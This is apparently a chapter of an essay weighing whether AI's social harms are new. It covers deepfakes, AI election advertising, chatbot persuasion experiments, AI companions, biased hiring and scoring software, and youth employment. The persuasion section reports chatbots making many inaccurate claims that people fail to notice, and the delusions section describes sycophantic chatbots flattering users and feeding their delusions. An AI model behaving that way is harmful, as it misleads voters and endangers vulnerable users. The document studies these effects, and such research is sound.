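In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) worries more that people will stop believing real recordings than that they will believe fake ones. Most of what we know about public events comes from what other people tell us, and recordings help keep those people honest. In 1974, President Nixon's aides were still telling the public that he was innocent of the Watergate cover-up. Then a tape emerged of him ordering the CIA to obstruct the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks.

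Rini thinks recordings do more good by making people careful in advance. After Donald Trump fired FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that he had tapes of their conversations. He never produced any, but many observers became more inclined to believe Comey, who had given his account knowing that a tape might exist. If a politician can plausibly call any recording a deepfake, this incentive to tell the truth weakens.

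Doubting a genuine recording can also be dangerous. In late 2018 President Ali Bongo of Gabon, who had been out of public view since a stroke, appeared in a video that some opponents called fake. The video was probably real, but Rini writes that the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that people never trusted the camera alone. When we believe a news photograph, we rely on photographers and editors who punish colleagues for faking, just as we rely on the people who designed, made and maintained a thermometer when we read it. Deepfakes make video somewhat less reliable, but it remains the same kind of evidence.

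He also shows that faking photographs is as old as photography. William Mumler sold photographs of "spirits", which he made by exposing a plate more than once. After his trial in 1869, the *New York World* asked who could ever trust a photograph again. Two years later Eugène Appert photographed posed actors, replaced their heads with those of defeated revolutionaries, and combined them with pictures of Paris streets. He sold the results as photographs of real atrocities. American newspapers routinely retouched photographs, and for a time "fake" was a neutral word for a journalistic technique. It became an insult as reporters, and later news photographers, built a professional identity around accuracy.

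Rini knew about much of this history and gives four reasons why deepfakes could still do more damage than retouched photographs:

- Moving pictures and sound are more gripping than stills.
- A faker can quickly produce new recordings to answer each doubt.
- Automation allows people to flood the public with contradictory videos.
- Video has been the check on doubtful photographs, and nothing similar stands behind video.

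An incident from 2016 illustrates the second point most clearly. A reporter accused Trump's campaign manager of grabbing her arm, and the campaign replied that none of the cameras present had captured it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles that showed him doing it. The videos were convincing because hardly anyone could have faked two matching videos overnight. In an interview with New Philosopher, Rini said the key change was cost, since film studios could make such fakes long before ordinary people could make them free on a phone.

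Both are partly right. Habgood-Coote's history is good evidence that trust can survive widespread fakery, but the professional norms he describes took decades to develop, and they restrain only people with a reputation to lose. Rini's fear is less convincing for public events that many people film. In August 2024 Trump claimed that a picture of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport near Detroit was made with AI. Reporters had been there, and many people had filmed the crowd, so the claim was easy to refute. With a secret recording of a private conversation, like Nixon's, there is usually no other recording to check it against, so a false claim that it is fake is much harder to refute.

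Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in surveys of more than 15,000 Americans between 2020 and 2022, before good video fakes were cheap. They found that politicians could regain some support by dismissing a true scandal as misinformation when people had read about it, but not when people had seen it on video. If a repeat of the study found that the denial now works for video too, video evidence would be a remedy that no longer works, and the harm would be new in the fifth sense.

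### Elections in 2024 and 2026

Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, call the widespread fears that AI fakes would disrupt the 2024 elections "overblown in light of the available evidence". In January of that year, a robocall in New Hampshire used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell Democrats not to vote in the state's primary, but he still won it. At the end of the year, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes that *Wired* had collected from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive anyone, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

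The evidence against an obvious catastrophe is stronger than the evidence against a small effect. Economists could detect Fox News's small effect on votes only because the channel reached some towns before others. Nobody had a comparable way to measure the effect of fakes that spread everywhere at once.

Campaigns used AI much more in the US midterm elections of November 2026. In January, Texas voters began seeing Senate campaign advertisements made mostly or wholly with AI, according to Deseret News (2026). One, from the Republican challenger Ken Paxton, showed his party's incumbent, John Cornyn, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. By one count, which Nieman Lab took from Poynter, campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. About 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

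The 3,000-fold increase implies spending of only about $60,000 in 2024, so almost any real use of the technology would have produced an enormous multiple. The total also does not show that the advertisements deceived anyone. Paxton's was obviously fabricated, and cartoonists have long drawn politicians in embarrassing company. Others only used the technology in place of stock footage.

Disclosure is a bigger worry. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% carried no disclosure. Utah requires campaigns to disclose AI in advertisements, but Deseret News reported in May that there was no federal rule. It is too early to estimate how many votes any of this changed.

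### Arguing with a chatbot

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), 2,306 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that supported either Harris or Trump. They rated the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after a short exchange. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Polskie Radio reported that these effects were about four times as large as those of video advertisements in earlier experiments. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

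A shift of 3.9 points on a rating scale does not mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides. Someone whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will still vote for Trump. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025) and had agreed to listen.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes chatbots persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation changed opinions 41–52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and 36–42% of its effect remained after a month. A smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one.

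Giving AI models personal information about the people they were trying to persuade added only 0.43 points to their effect on average, and never more than one point. Many people fear that AI will use such information to find the perfect argument for each voter, but telling the models to use lots of facts and evidence worked much better. That instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the simple instruction.

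But the claims were often inaccurate. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that their most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both projects, told Science News. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

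Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told them all to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai (2025) suggest in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that such persuasion can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge.

#### Against champions and canvassers

These experiments compared AI with messages, advertisements or nothing. The obvious historical comparison is a person who argues well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison by recruiting people to compete with AI for cash prizes of up to £1,000. The recruits included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had three weeks to prepare. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on a 100-point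 scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

| Persuader | Points moved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without these limits | about 13 to 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This practice may have helped a little, though the improvement could easily be due to chance. The debaters caught up only when the researchers slowed the AI down. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them.

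In a final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. So the AI could change behaviour as well as survey answers. However, the 2026 paper *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that the conversations that change attitudes most are not necessarily the ones that get people to act.

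Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also asked for donations again, about four and a half months after the first request, and found no lasting effect from either the AI or the human persuaders.

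A chatbot that makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour is giving reasons, but nobody can check them at that speed. People were also very bad at noticing errors. Their sense of whether the chatbot had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. Whether this is manipulation depends on why people changed their minds. If they did so because one of the many arguments was good, they were persuaded in the ordinary sense. If they took the number of arguments as a sign that the case was strong, the chatbot was exploiting a weakness in their judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data cannot distinguish these explanations.

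### A conversation with everyone at once

The main change AI brings to persuasion is that one campaign can now argue with a whole electorate at once. Previously, a campaign that wanted to hear voters' replies had to send canvassers to one household at a time, because broadcasts reached everyone but only went one way. AI makes the same kinds of argument as human debaters, and is no more persuasive than they are when limited to their pace. Tailoring the arguments to each listener adds little.

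Suppose a campaign wants to talk to each of 100,000 undecided voters for 14 minutes, the typical length in the debating experiment. That would take about 23,300 hours, or nearly six weeks of full-time work for 100 canvassers. Software could do it in an evening. This is amplification, but it may also pass a threshold, because a campaign that has to ration its canvassers will send them to marginal districts, but with cheap software it can try to talk to everyone.

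Political campaigns have begun using AI to persuade voters by text. Javaid (2026) reports in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that software companies now train bots to sound like particular candidates and hold personalised text conversations with thousands of voters at once. The bots also record what each voter wants. A founder of one such company told Campaigns & Elections that open-ended conversations could increase the impact of campaigns' texting. The founder has a commercial interest in that claim, and there do not yet seem to be published trials of how these texts affect votes.

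Simon and colleagues' argument about demand applies here too. The voters in the experiments were paid to take part, but a voter at home can ignore a text message. When arguments cost almost nothing to produce, voters' attention is the limit, and every campaign will compete for it with the same tools. The small effects of these conversations could then cancel out, unless one side has far more of them than the other.

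Who supplies the arguments may matter more. If both parties use AI models from the same few companies to persuade voters, those companies could influence elections by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for. Newspaper owners have had comparable power over what they print, but telephone companies never chose what canvassers said on their lines.

The effects also fade quickly, so chatbots are likely to have the most influence on people who talk to them often. These people mostly want help, advice or company, and few want to argue about politics.

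### One-sided friendships

In 1956 the researchers Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how radio and television performers create an illusion of friendship, which they called para-social interaction. The viewer feels that he knows a host who does not know he exists. One of their examples was *Lonesome Gal*, an American radio programme in which an unnamed woman spoke to each listener as if he were her lover and had just come home tired. Thousands of men wrote to her, and some proposed marriage. Horton and Wohl thought such attachments were usually harmless and became a problem mainly when they replaced ordinary social life.

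The Lonesome Gal could not answer her listeners' questions. Ten years later, a computer program could reply to people in a crude way. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. If someone typed that she was unhappy, it might ask how long she had been unhappy. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write ELIZA, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. He later wrote that short exposure to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

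Current AI companions remember earlier conversations, speak aloud, and are available all night. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, reported in November 2026, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. But about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI had not completely replaced human friends for most respondents.

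We can't tell from the survey whether AI made people lonely or lonely people turned to AI. In 1941, Mary Preston likewise couldn't tell whether radio dramas made children nervous or nervous children listened to them more. A four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in 2025, with nearly 1,000 participants, only partly solved this problem. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to spend on them. Those who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, which could be because the loneliest people chose to use it most. In other experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely for a while, about as much as talking to another person did.

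A better test became possible in November 2025, when Character.AI, a popular companion service, stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Researchers could compare the loneliness of users just under 18 with that of users just over 18, before and after the change. They would have to check how many of the younger users lied about their age or moved to another app.

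Companion apps also allow a company to change or delete someone's closest confidant. In February 2023 the makers of Replika, one of the first widely used companion apps, stopped it from having erotic conversations with users. Many users complained that their partner had become cold or had turned into someone else, and some described grief. Viewers have mourned characters from cancelled programmes, but those characters had never talked with them about their own lives. Losing someone you are attached to is an old harm, but it is harder to find an earlier case in which a software update could take that person away from thousands of people on the same day.

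### Delusions

The view that AI's harms are older harms made larger is hardest to defend in the case of people who seem to have lost touch with reality during long conversations with a chatbot. Journalists have called this "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. In typical reports, users come to believe that they have made a great scientific discovery, that the chatbot is conscious, or that it has chosen them for a mission.

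Delusions about machines are at least two centuries old. In 1810 the apothecary John Haslam published an account of James Tilly Matthews, a patient at London's Bethlem hospital, who believed a gang was controlling his mind with a machine called the air loom. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described patients who thought "influencing machines" were putting thoughts into their heads. People who become psychotic often have delusions about the technology of their day, so some would have delusions about AI even if chatbots had never harmed anyone.

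But Matthews's machine did not exist, so it could not agree with him as a chatbot can. Developers have trained many chatbots partly on what users like, which can make them sycophantic, or too ready to agree and flatter. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT for this reason in April 2025. Someone who tells a sceptical friend about a cosmic mission will usually meet some resistance, whereas a sycophantic chatbot may help to work out the details. Psychiatrists have long known a human version of this, *folie à deux*, in which one person comes to share another's delusion. The second person is normally a close relative or partner, so most people have few candidates for the role, but a chatbot can fill it for anyone at any hour.

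A case published by San Francisco psychiatrists in 2025 shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a delusion. A 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis became convinced that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which assured her she was not crazy. She had hardly slept and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either could have contributed. The chatbot may have started the delusion, made an existing one worse, or merely given it a subject.

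Individual cases can't show how common the problem is. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it then had. But several people in every thousand have a psychotic disorder in any year, so we would expect many users to have one even if the chatbot had made nobody ill. To estimate how many cases chatbots add, researchers would need to know whether psychosis has become more common among similar people since they began using chatbots. Hospital records could show a large increase, but a small one might look like ordinary variation, and doctors who have read about "AI psychosis" are now more likely to ask about chatbots.

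None of this is new by the first of the five tests, because people have always had an interest in staying sane. The case for novelty is stronger under the second test, which is whether the harm involves a causal step that was impossible before. Flatterers and cult leaders also feed people's delusions, but they are people who want something and cannot be available at all hours. A chatbot can encourage a delusion even though nobody designed it to deceive the user, and in a conversation that no other person sees. If the clinical reports are right about the cause, this is a new way of developing an old illness.

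Researchers who stress AI's continuity with older technologies did not foresee AI companions or "AI psychosis". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that both took most observers by surprise, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised. They do not see this as a problem for their view, because cars and social media also had social effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone. That is a fair defence of calling AI "normal", but it weakens the claim that history is the best guide to what comes next.

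How much it weakens that claim depends on the past cases chosen for comparison. Most people who wrote about chatbots and society in 2023 compared them with fake news and Photoshop, and so asked whether people would believe false stories. ELIZA would have been a better comparison. Weizenbaum warned about attachment and delusion nearly fifty years earlier, after watching people use the program, which could do little more than repeat their own words back to them.

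## Inequality and discrimination

Organisations scored people on paper long before software helped decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men on parole from Illinois prisons and listed 21 factors associated with success or failure. A prisoner got one point for each factor in his favour. One factor was "social type", which included "hobo" and "ne'er-do-well".

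### How old records shape new decisions

The strongest argument for continuity is that software trained on records of the past tends to repeat it. Three American scholars have made influential versions of this argument. Virginia Eubanks describes how Indiana hired IBM in 2006 to automate its welfare applications. Over three years the state denied about a million of them, 54% more than in the previous three, often because it treated a missing document as a refusal to cooperate. Safiya Noble, in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), found pornography among the first results of a Google search for "black girls". Ruha Benjamin, in *Race After Technology* (2019), discusses a 2016 beauty contest judged by software, in which only one of the 44 winners had visibly dark skin.

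Indiana's system fits the argument least well, because it did not learn from records. Officials wanted to cut costs and fraud, and the software applied their rules more rigidly than caseworkers had. The search engine and the beauty judge learned from what people had already clicked on, linked to and photographed.

Researchers have traced the whole process most clearly in de Kok's example, the hospital program that overlooked many Black patients. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues obtained its scores for nearly 50,000 patients at one hospital and compared them with the patients' medical records. The bias entered in four steps:

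1. **The record.** The program learned from insurance claims. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they found it harder to get care.
2. **The proxy.** The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need. Need is hard to measure, so the developers had the program predict each patient's future costs instead.
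3. **The score.** A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.
4. **The decision.** The hospital considered everyone above the cut-off for extra help. Black patients made up 17.7% of this group. If the program had ranked equally sick patients equally, they would have made up 46.5%.

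The program did not use race. A clerk who ranked patients by last year's bills would have made the same mistake, so neither the harm nor the way it came about was new. But the clerk's mistake would have affected one hospital, whereas programs of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year, by an industry estimate. The researchers found a fairly simple fix. They reduced the bias by 84% by having the program predict a mixture of cost and illness.

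Many of the systems in this debate are barely AI. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a list they helped compile of about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression, which adds up a small number of weighted factors much as Burgess added up his points. None used the kind of model behind chatbots. One reason is that complicated models are harder to check. A tool meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases, and one of the signs it had learned to look for was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

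This supports the continuity thesis, since a harm that regression causes can't be new with AI. It also means that the problems critics call "AI bias" are often problems of bureaucracy. The list is less informative about hiring in 2026, because employers can now ask a chatbot to rank CVs.

### Screening by computer game

The best recent data on hiring come from pymetrics, a company that had job applicants play short computer games to measure traits such as attention and appetite for risk. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about four million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each job, pymetrics collected game results from at least 50 people already doing it, then trained a model to tell them apart from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and those below 0.5, about 42% of the total,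 were marked "do not recommend". The average position attracted 2,404 applications, so a recruiter was unlikely to look again at applicants marked this way.

American regulators use a rule of thumb to spot possible discrimination. They may investigate if a group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is too large to be chance. If a model recommends 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, so the employer may have to justify using the model.

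Pymetrics passed the test across all jobs together, recommending 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. But Bommasani and colleagues also checked each job separately, and found that about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants and 5% failed it for Asian applicants. The positions that failed for Black applicants received about a quarter of all applications from Black people, because some of them were popular. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to recommending only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which would look fair if one counted only the total recommendations. The same data can therefore suggest discrimination or not, depending on whether the jobs are judged together or separately, and the law's usual practice of judging one job at a time seems right here.

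Bommasani and colleagues could not tell from the data why the gaps arose, or whether people who did well in the games did well in the job. The models may have learned the biases of earlier recruiters, because they learned from the people those recruiters had hired. Researchers could test this by checking whether the gaps are largest where the 50 employees included the fewest Black people.

The games should also be compared with the hiring methods they replaced. In an earlier experiment, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in about 7% of the jobs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 11%, because pymetrics had real applicants who differed in more than their names. But it suggests that an applicant who avoided the games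 would still have faced discrimination.

### Rejected by everyone

Many employers buy their software from the same few companies, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. The best argument that automated decisions cause a new harm starts from this shared software and has little to do with biased records.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good candidates. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good candidate is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 20%, because they all reject the same candidates.

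If 1,000 good candidates apply to all ten employers, there will be about 2,000 wrongful rejections whether the employers judge independently or share a model. Independent judgments spread these rejections out, so almost everyone gets through somewhere, while a shared model rejects the same 200 people at all ten employers.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued that an employer who rejects an applicant for a silly reason does not usually wrong her much, because she can try elsewhere. If every employer rejects her for the same reason, the wrong is more serious because she loses access to a whole area of life. Creel and Hellman suggested adding some randomness to the decisions so that no single quirk can shut a person out completely.

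Sharing a hiring algorithm may hurt employers too. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled two firms that hire from the same applicants. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. They showed that each firm can be better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, even when the two hires together are worse than if both firms had kept their recruiters. This can happen because a second recruiter might spot someone the first overlooked, while the algorithm overlooks the same people at both firms.

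#### What the measurements show

Real employers fall somewhere between making fully independent decisions and all using the same model. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied for four pymetrics jobs were not recommended for any of them. If each job had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were rejected every time, while the same rough calculation would give about one in 6,000. However, only 522 people applied for exactly ten jobs, so the 4% is about 21 people.

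One likely reason is that pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them. Someone who played badly because they were tired one day could have that result used by several employers during that time.

Another possible reason is that some applicants were unsuitable for all these jobs, and ten independent recruiters would also have rejected them. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were. They point out that in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, where many firms made separate decisions, the rate of universal rejection was about what we would expect if those decisions were independent. But that experiment used invented applicants designed to be about equally appealing. With no weak candidates for every firm to reject, we would expect the firms' decisions to look independent, so the experiment is a poor baseline for real applicants.

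Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. In a simulation where people applied to a more plausible range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below one in 1,000, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. The extra applications are a burden on someone looking for work, but the effect is much smaller than the 20% in the ten-employer example.

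Using different suppliers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank the same CVs, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With independent rankings, the figure would be 0.3% (0.75^20), and with one model for all 20 firms it would be 75%. However, every simulated firm had the same job description, so good human recruiters would also have agreed a lot. Researchers need to know who would have done the job well to separate shared mistakes from shared good judgement.

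#### Blacklists, credit scores and prejudice

One objection is that employers have a certain number of jobs to fill, however they choose people. If ten firms each hire one person from the same 100 applicants, 90 people go without a job whether or not the firms share a model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) makes this point, and adds that rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all, because once the first firm has hired the top candidate on the shared list, the second hires the next. Sharing a model therefore changes who goes without work more than how many people do.

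Who goes without work still matters, especially over time. Independent mistakes leave out different people each year, while a shared model may leave out the same people until somebody replaces it. The objection is also weaker for loans, because a bank that wrongly refuses a reliable borrower does not have to lend the money to somebody else. Shared mistakes can therefore reduce the total number of people who get credit.

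A more damaging objection is that people were refused everywhere before AI. In 2009 Britain's data protection regulator raided the Consulting Association, which kept secret files on 3,213 construction workers. More than 40 building firms paid to check names against the files, many of which recorded union activity or complaints about safety. Credit scores have linked American lenders' decisions for decades, and the files they are based on contain errors. In 2013 the FTC reported that 5% of consumers had errors serious enough that they might pay more for a loan. In the largest precedent, most employers in the American South refused to consider Black applicants for skilled jobs for much of the twentieth century. They needed no shared files to do this, and their reason, race, was at least as arbitrary as any quirk in a model.

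So universal refusal is not new, and neither is the interest it harms. The case for novelty is stronger under the fifth test, whether a remedy that used to work now fails. Since 1970, Americans have had the right to see their credit files and have false entries corrected. A blacklisted builder could sue once he found the list. Discrimination law protects people who share a trait such as race or sex. But the 21 people whom pymetrics turned down ten times may have nothing in common except how they play certain games. They do not know about each other, and they have no false entry to correct. Their main remedy was to wait 330 days and play again.

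This failure is partly due to how the law is written. A law could require suppliers to report how often the same people fail everywhere, or to offer a second assessment by a different method. If a harm counts as new only when no competent rewriting of the law would help, shared models have not yet produced a new harm.

### Weavers and telephone operators

Apart from discrimination in who gets a job, AI might change how many jobs there are. The precedents for this are the machines that replaced workers in earlier periods.

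Britain had more than 200,000 handloom weavers around 1820 and fewer than 50,000 by 1850, after factories adopted the power loom. Their pay collapsed long before most of them left the trade. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. After 1840, wages began to keep pace with output, but a weaver who lost his livelihood in 1825 was unlikely to benefit.

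The American telephone company AT&T's move to automatic switching is a better experiment, because it replaced operators in different cities at different times, mostly between 1920 and 1940. Most operators were young women. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that women who were operators when their city switched were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who did work were often in lower-paid jobs. But young women who reached working age after the switch were about as likely to find a job as before, working instead as typists, secretaries and waitresses.

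Computers later took over much routine clerical and factory work, and many middle-paid jobs disappeared while high-paid and low-paid jobs multiplied. All three episodes hurt particular groups of workers badly but didn't leave most people unemployed, largely because new kinds of work appeared. David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

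### Young workers since 2022

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses the payroll records of several million American workers up to June 2026 to compare occupations by "exposure", a measure of how many of a job's tasks AI could do or speed up. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the less exposed occupations rose by about 10%. Employment in the more exposed occupations is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

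Firms hired fewer of these young people, but few lost a job to AI, and the rate at which they left or lost jobs went down. The decline in their employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and did not appear where people mostly use it to help them do the task themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience, which beginners lack. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

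In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, for the Banque de France, October 2026) also found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Press reports put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29 (Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*) and the fall in junior office hiring at 28% (Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026)). But firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment.

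Statistics Canada, however, found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Head Topics reported that hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier Statistics Canada paper, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown since late 2022, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. In that paper, Mehdi and Frenette add that some trends began before AI was widely available, and that the pandemic, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States could explain others.

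#### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different things. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the American sample, and a little over half of them began in exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall among those in exposed occupations comes to about 1% of all jobs. A study of total employment could easily miss it, so the French findings on hiring and on headcount are compatible with each other and with the American ones.

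The American figure is a gap between two groups of young workers. If hiring falls for all young people, as it seems to have done in Canada, the gap may be small even though young people are struggling. Such a broad fall points to a cause other than AI, such as a weak economy in which firms neither hire nor fire.

The payroll data may also exaggerate the problem. They cover only firms that were in business throughout the period, most of them fairly large, so they miss young people who joined start-ups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with a large government survey for 2022 to 2024. In the payroll records, young workers' employment grew 13 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the gap was only 2 points, which could be chance. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services,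 where both showed a gap of more than 20 points, but different results for education, health and public administration.

Education is harder to separate from the effect of AI. Exposed jobs mostly employ graduates, and today's young graduates had their schooling disrupted by the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for how many graduates each occupation employs, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations halved, from 18 points to 9. The lower estimate is better if graduates are struggling for some reason other than AI, but if AI is replacing what they learned at university, allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect and the higher estimate is better. Other researchers think remote work explains much of the fall in junior hiring, because beginners are harder to train remotely, though allowing for it made little difference in the payroll data.

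The timing gives some support to both sides. Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, and their later decline began before ChatGPT. But by November 2022 they were back to roughly their pre-pandemic position compared with other jobs, and they kept falling for more than three years, which a simple return to normal wouldn't explain. Employment of exposed young workers also fell most in the states where people use AI most. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some American office jobs, but we can't yet say by how much.

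DG Trésor, the French treasury, notes that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons, so a company's own explanation is not enough to show that AI caused them.

### What a break with the past would look like

So far, nothing in these figures is different in kind from what happened to the telephone operators. A technology has probably made one sort of entry-level job scarcer, and the effect falls mainly on the young. The operators' successors found other work, but it is too early to know whether that will happen again. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs has offset most, but not all, of the loss. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 2% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, while employment had grown in every older group.

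The clearest sign of a break from the past would be that new kinds of work stop appearing for people. A power loom could not type letters, so offices that needed typists had to hire people. AI is more general. If a model can learn a new task as soon as somebody invents it, and do it for less than a person's wage, new tasks will not create new jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to whatever AI does not yet do well, including supervising AI, as they did after earlier automation. That depends on such work lasting long enough for people to train for it.

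A shortage of new tasks would not by itself show that AI was responsible, because new tasks had already fallen behind automation. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that between 1947 and 1987, new tasks created demand for American labour about as fast as automation removed it. Between 1987 and 2017, automation removed it about twice as fast as new tasks created it. Any break caused by AI would have to be a change from this later pattern.

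The effects could also reach senior staff. Junior staff do routine work partly to learn how to do the rest, and a law firm that hires no trainees this year will have fewer experienced lawyers of its own in ten years. If AI can do senior work by then, experienced workers will lose the protection they seem to have now. If it can't, experienced people will become scarce and expensive, and firms will have a reason to start training beginners again.

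A break from the past would probably show up late in total employment. Electric power stations opened in the 1880s, but factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to rebuild them around it. Researchers could learn more, and sooner, by studying today's young workers the way Feigenbaum and Gross studied telephone operators. They would follow people who turned 22 just before and just after ChatGPT came out, in places where firms adopted AI early and places where they did so late, and compare what each group earns at 32.

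## Harms in which the machine itself acts

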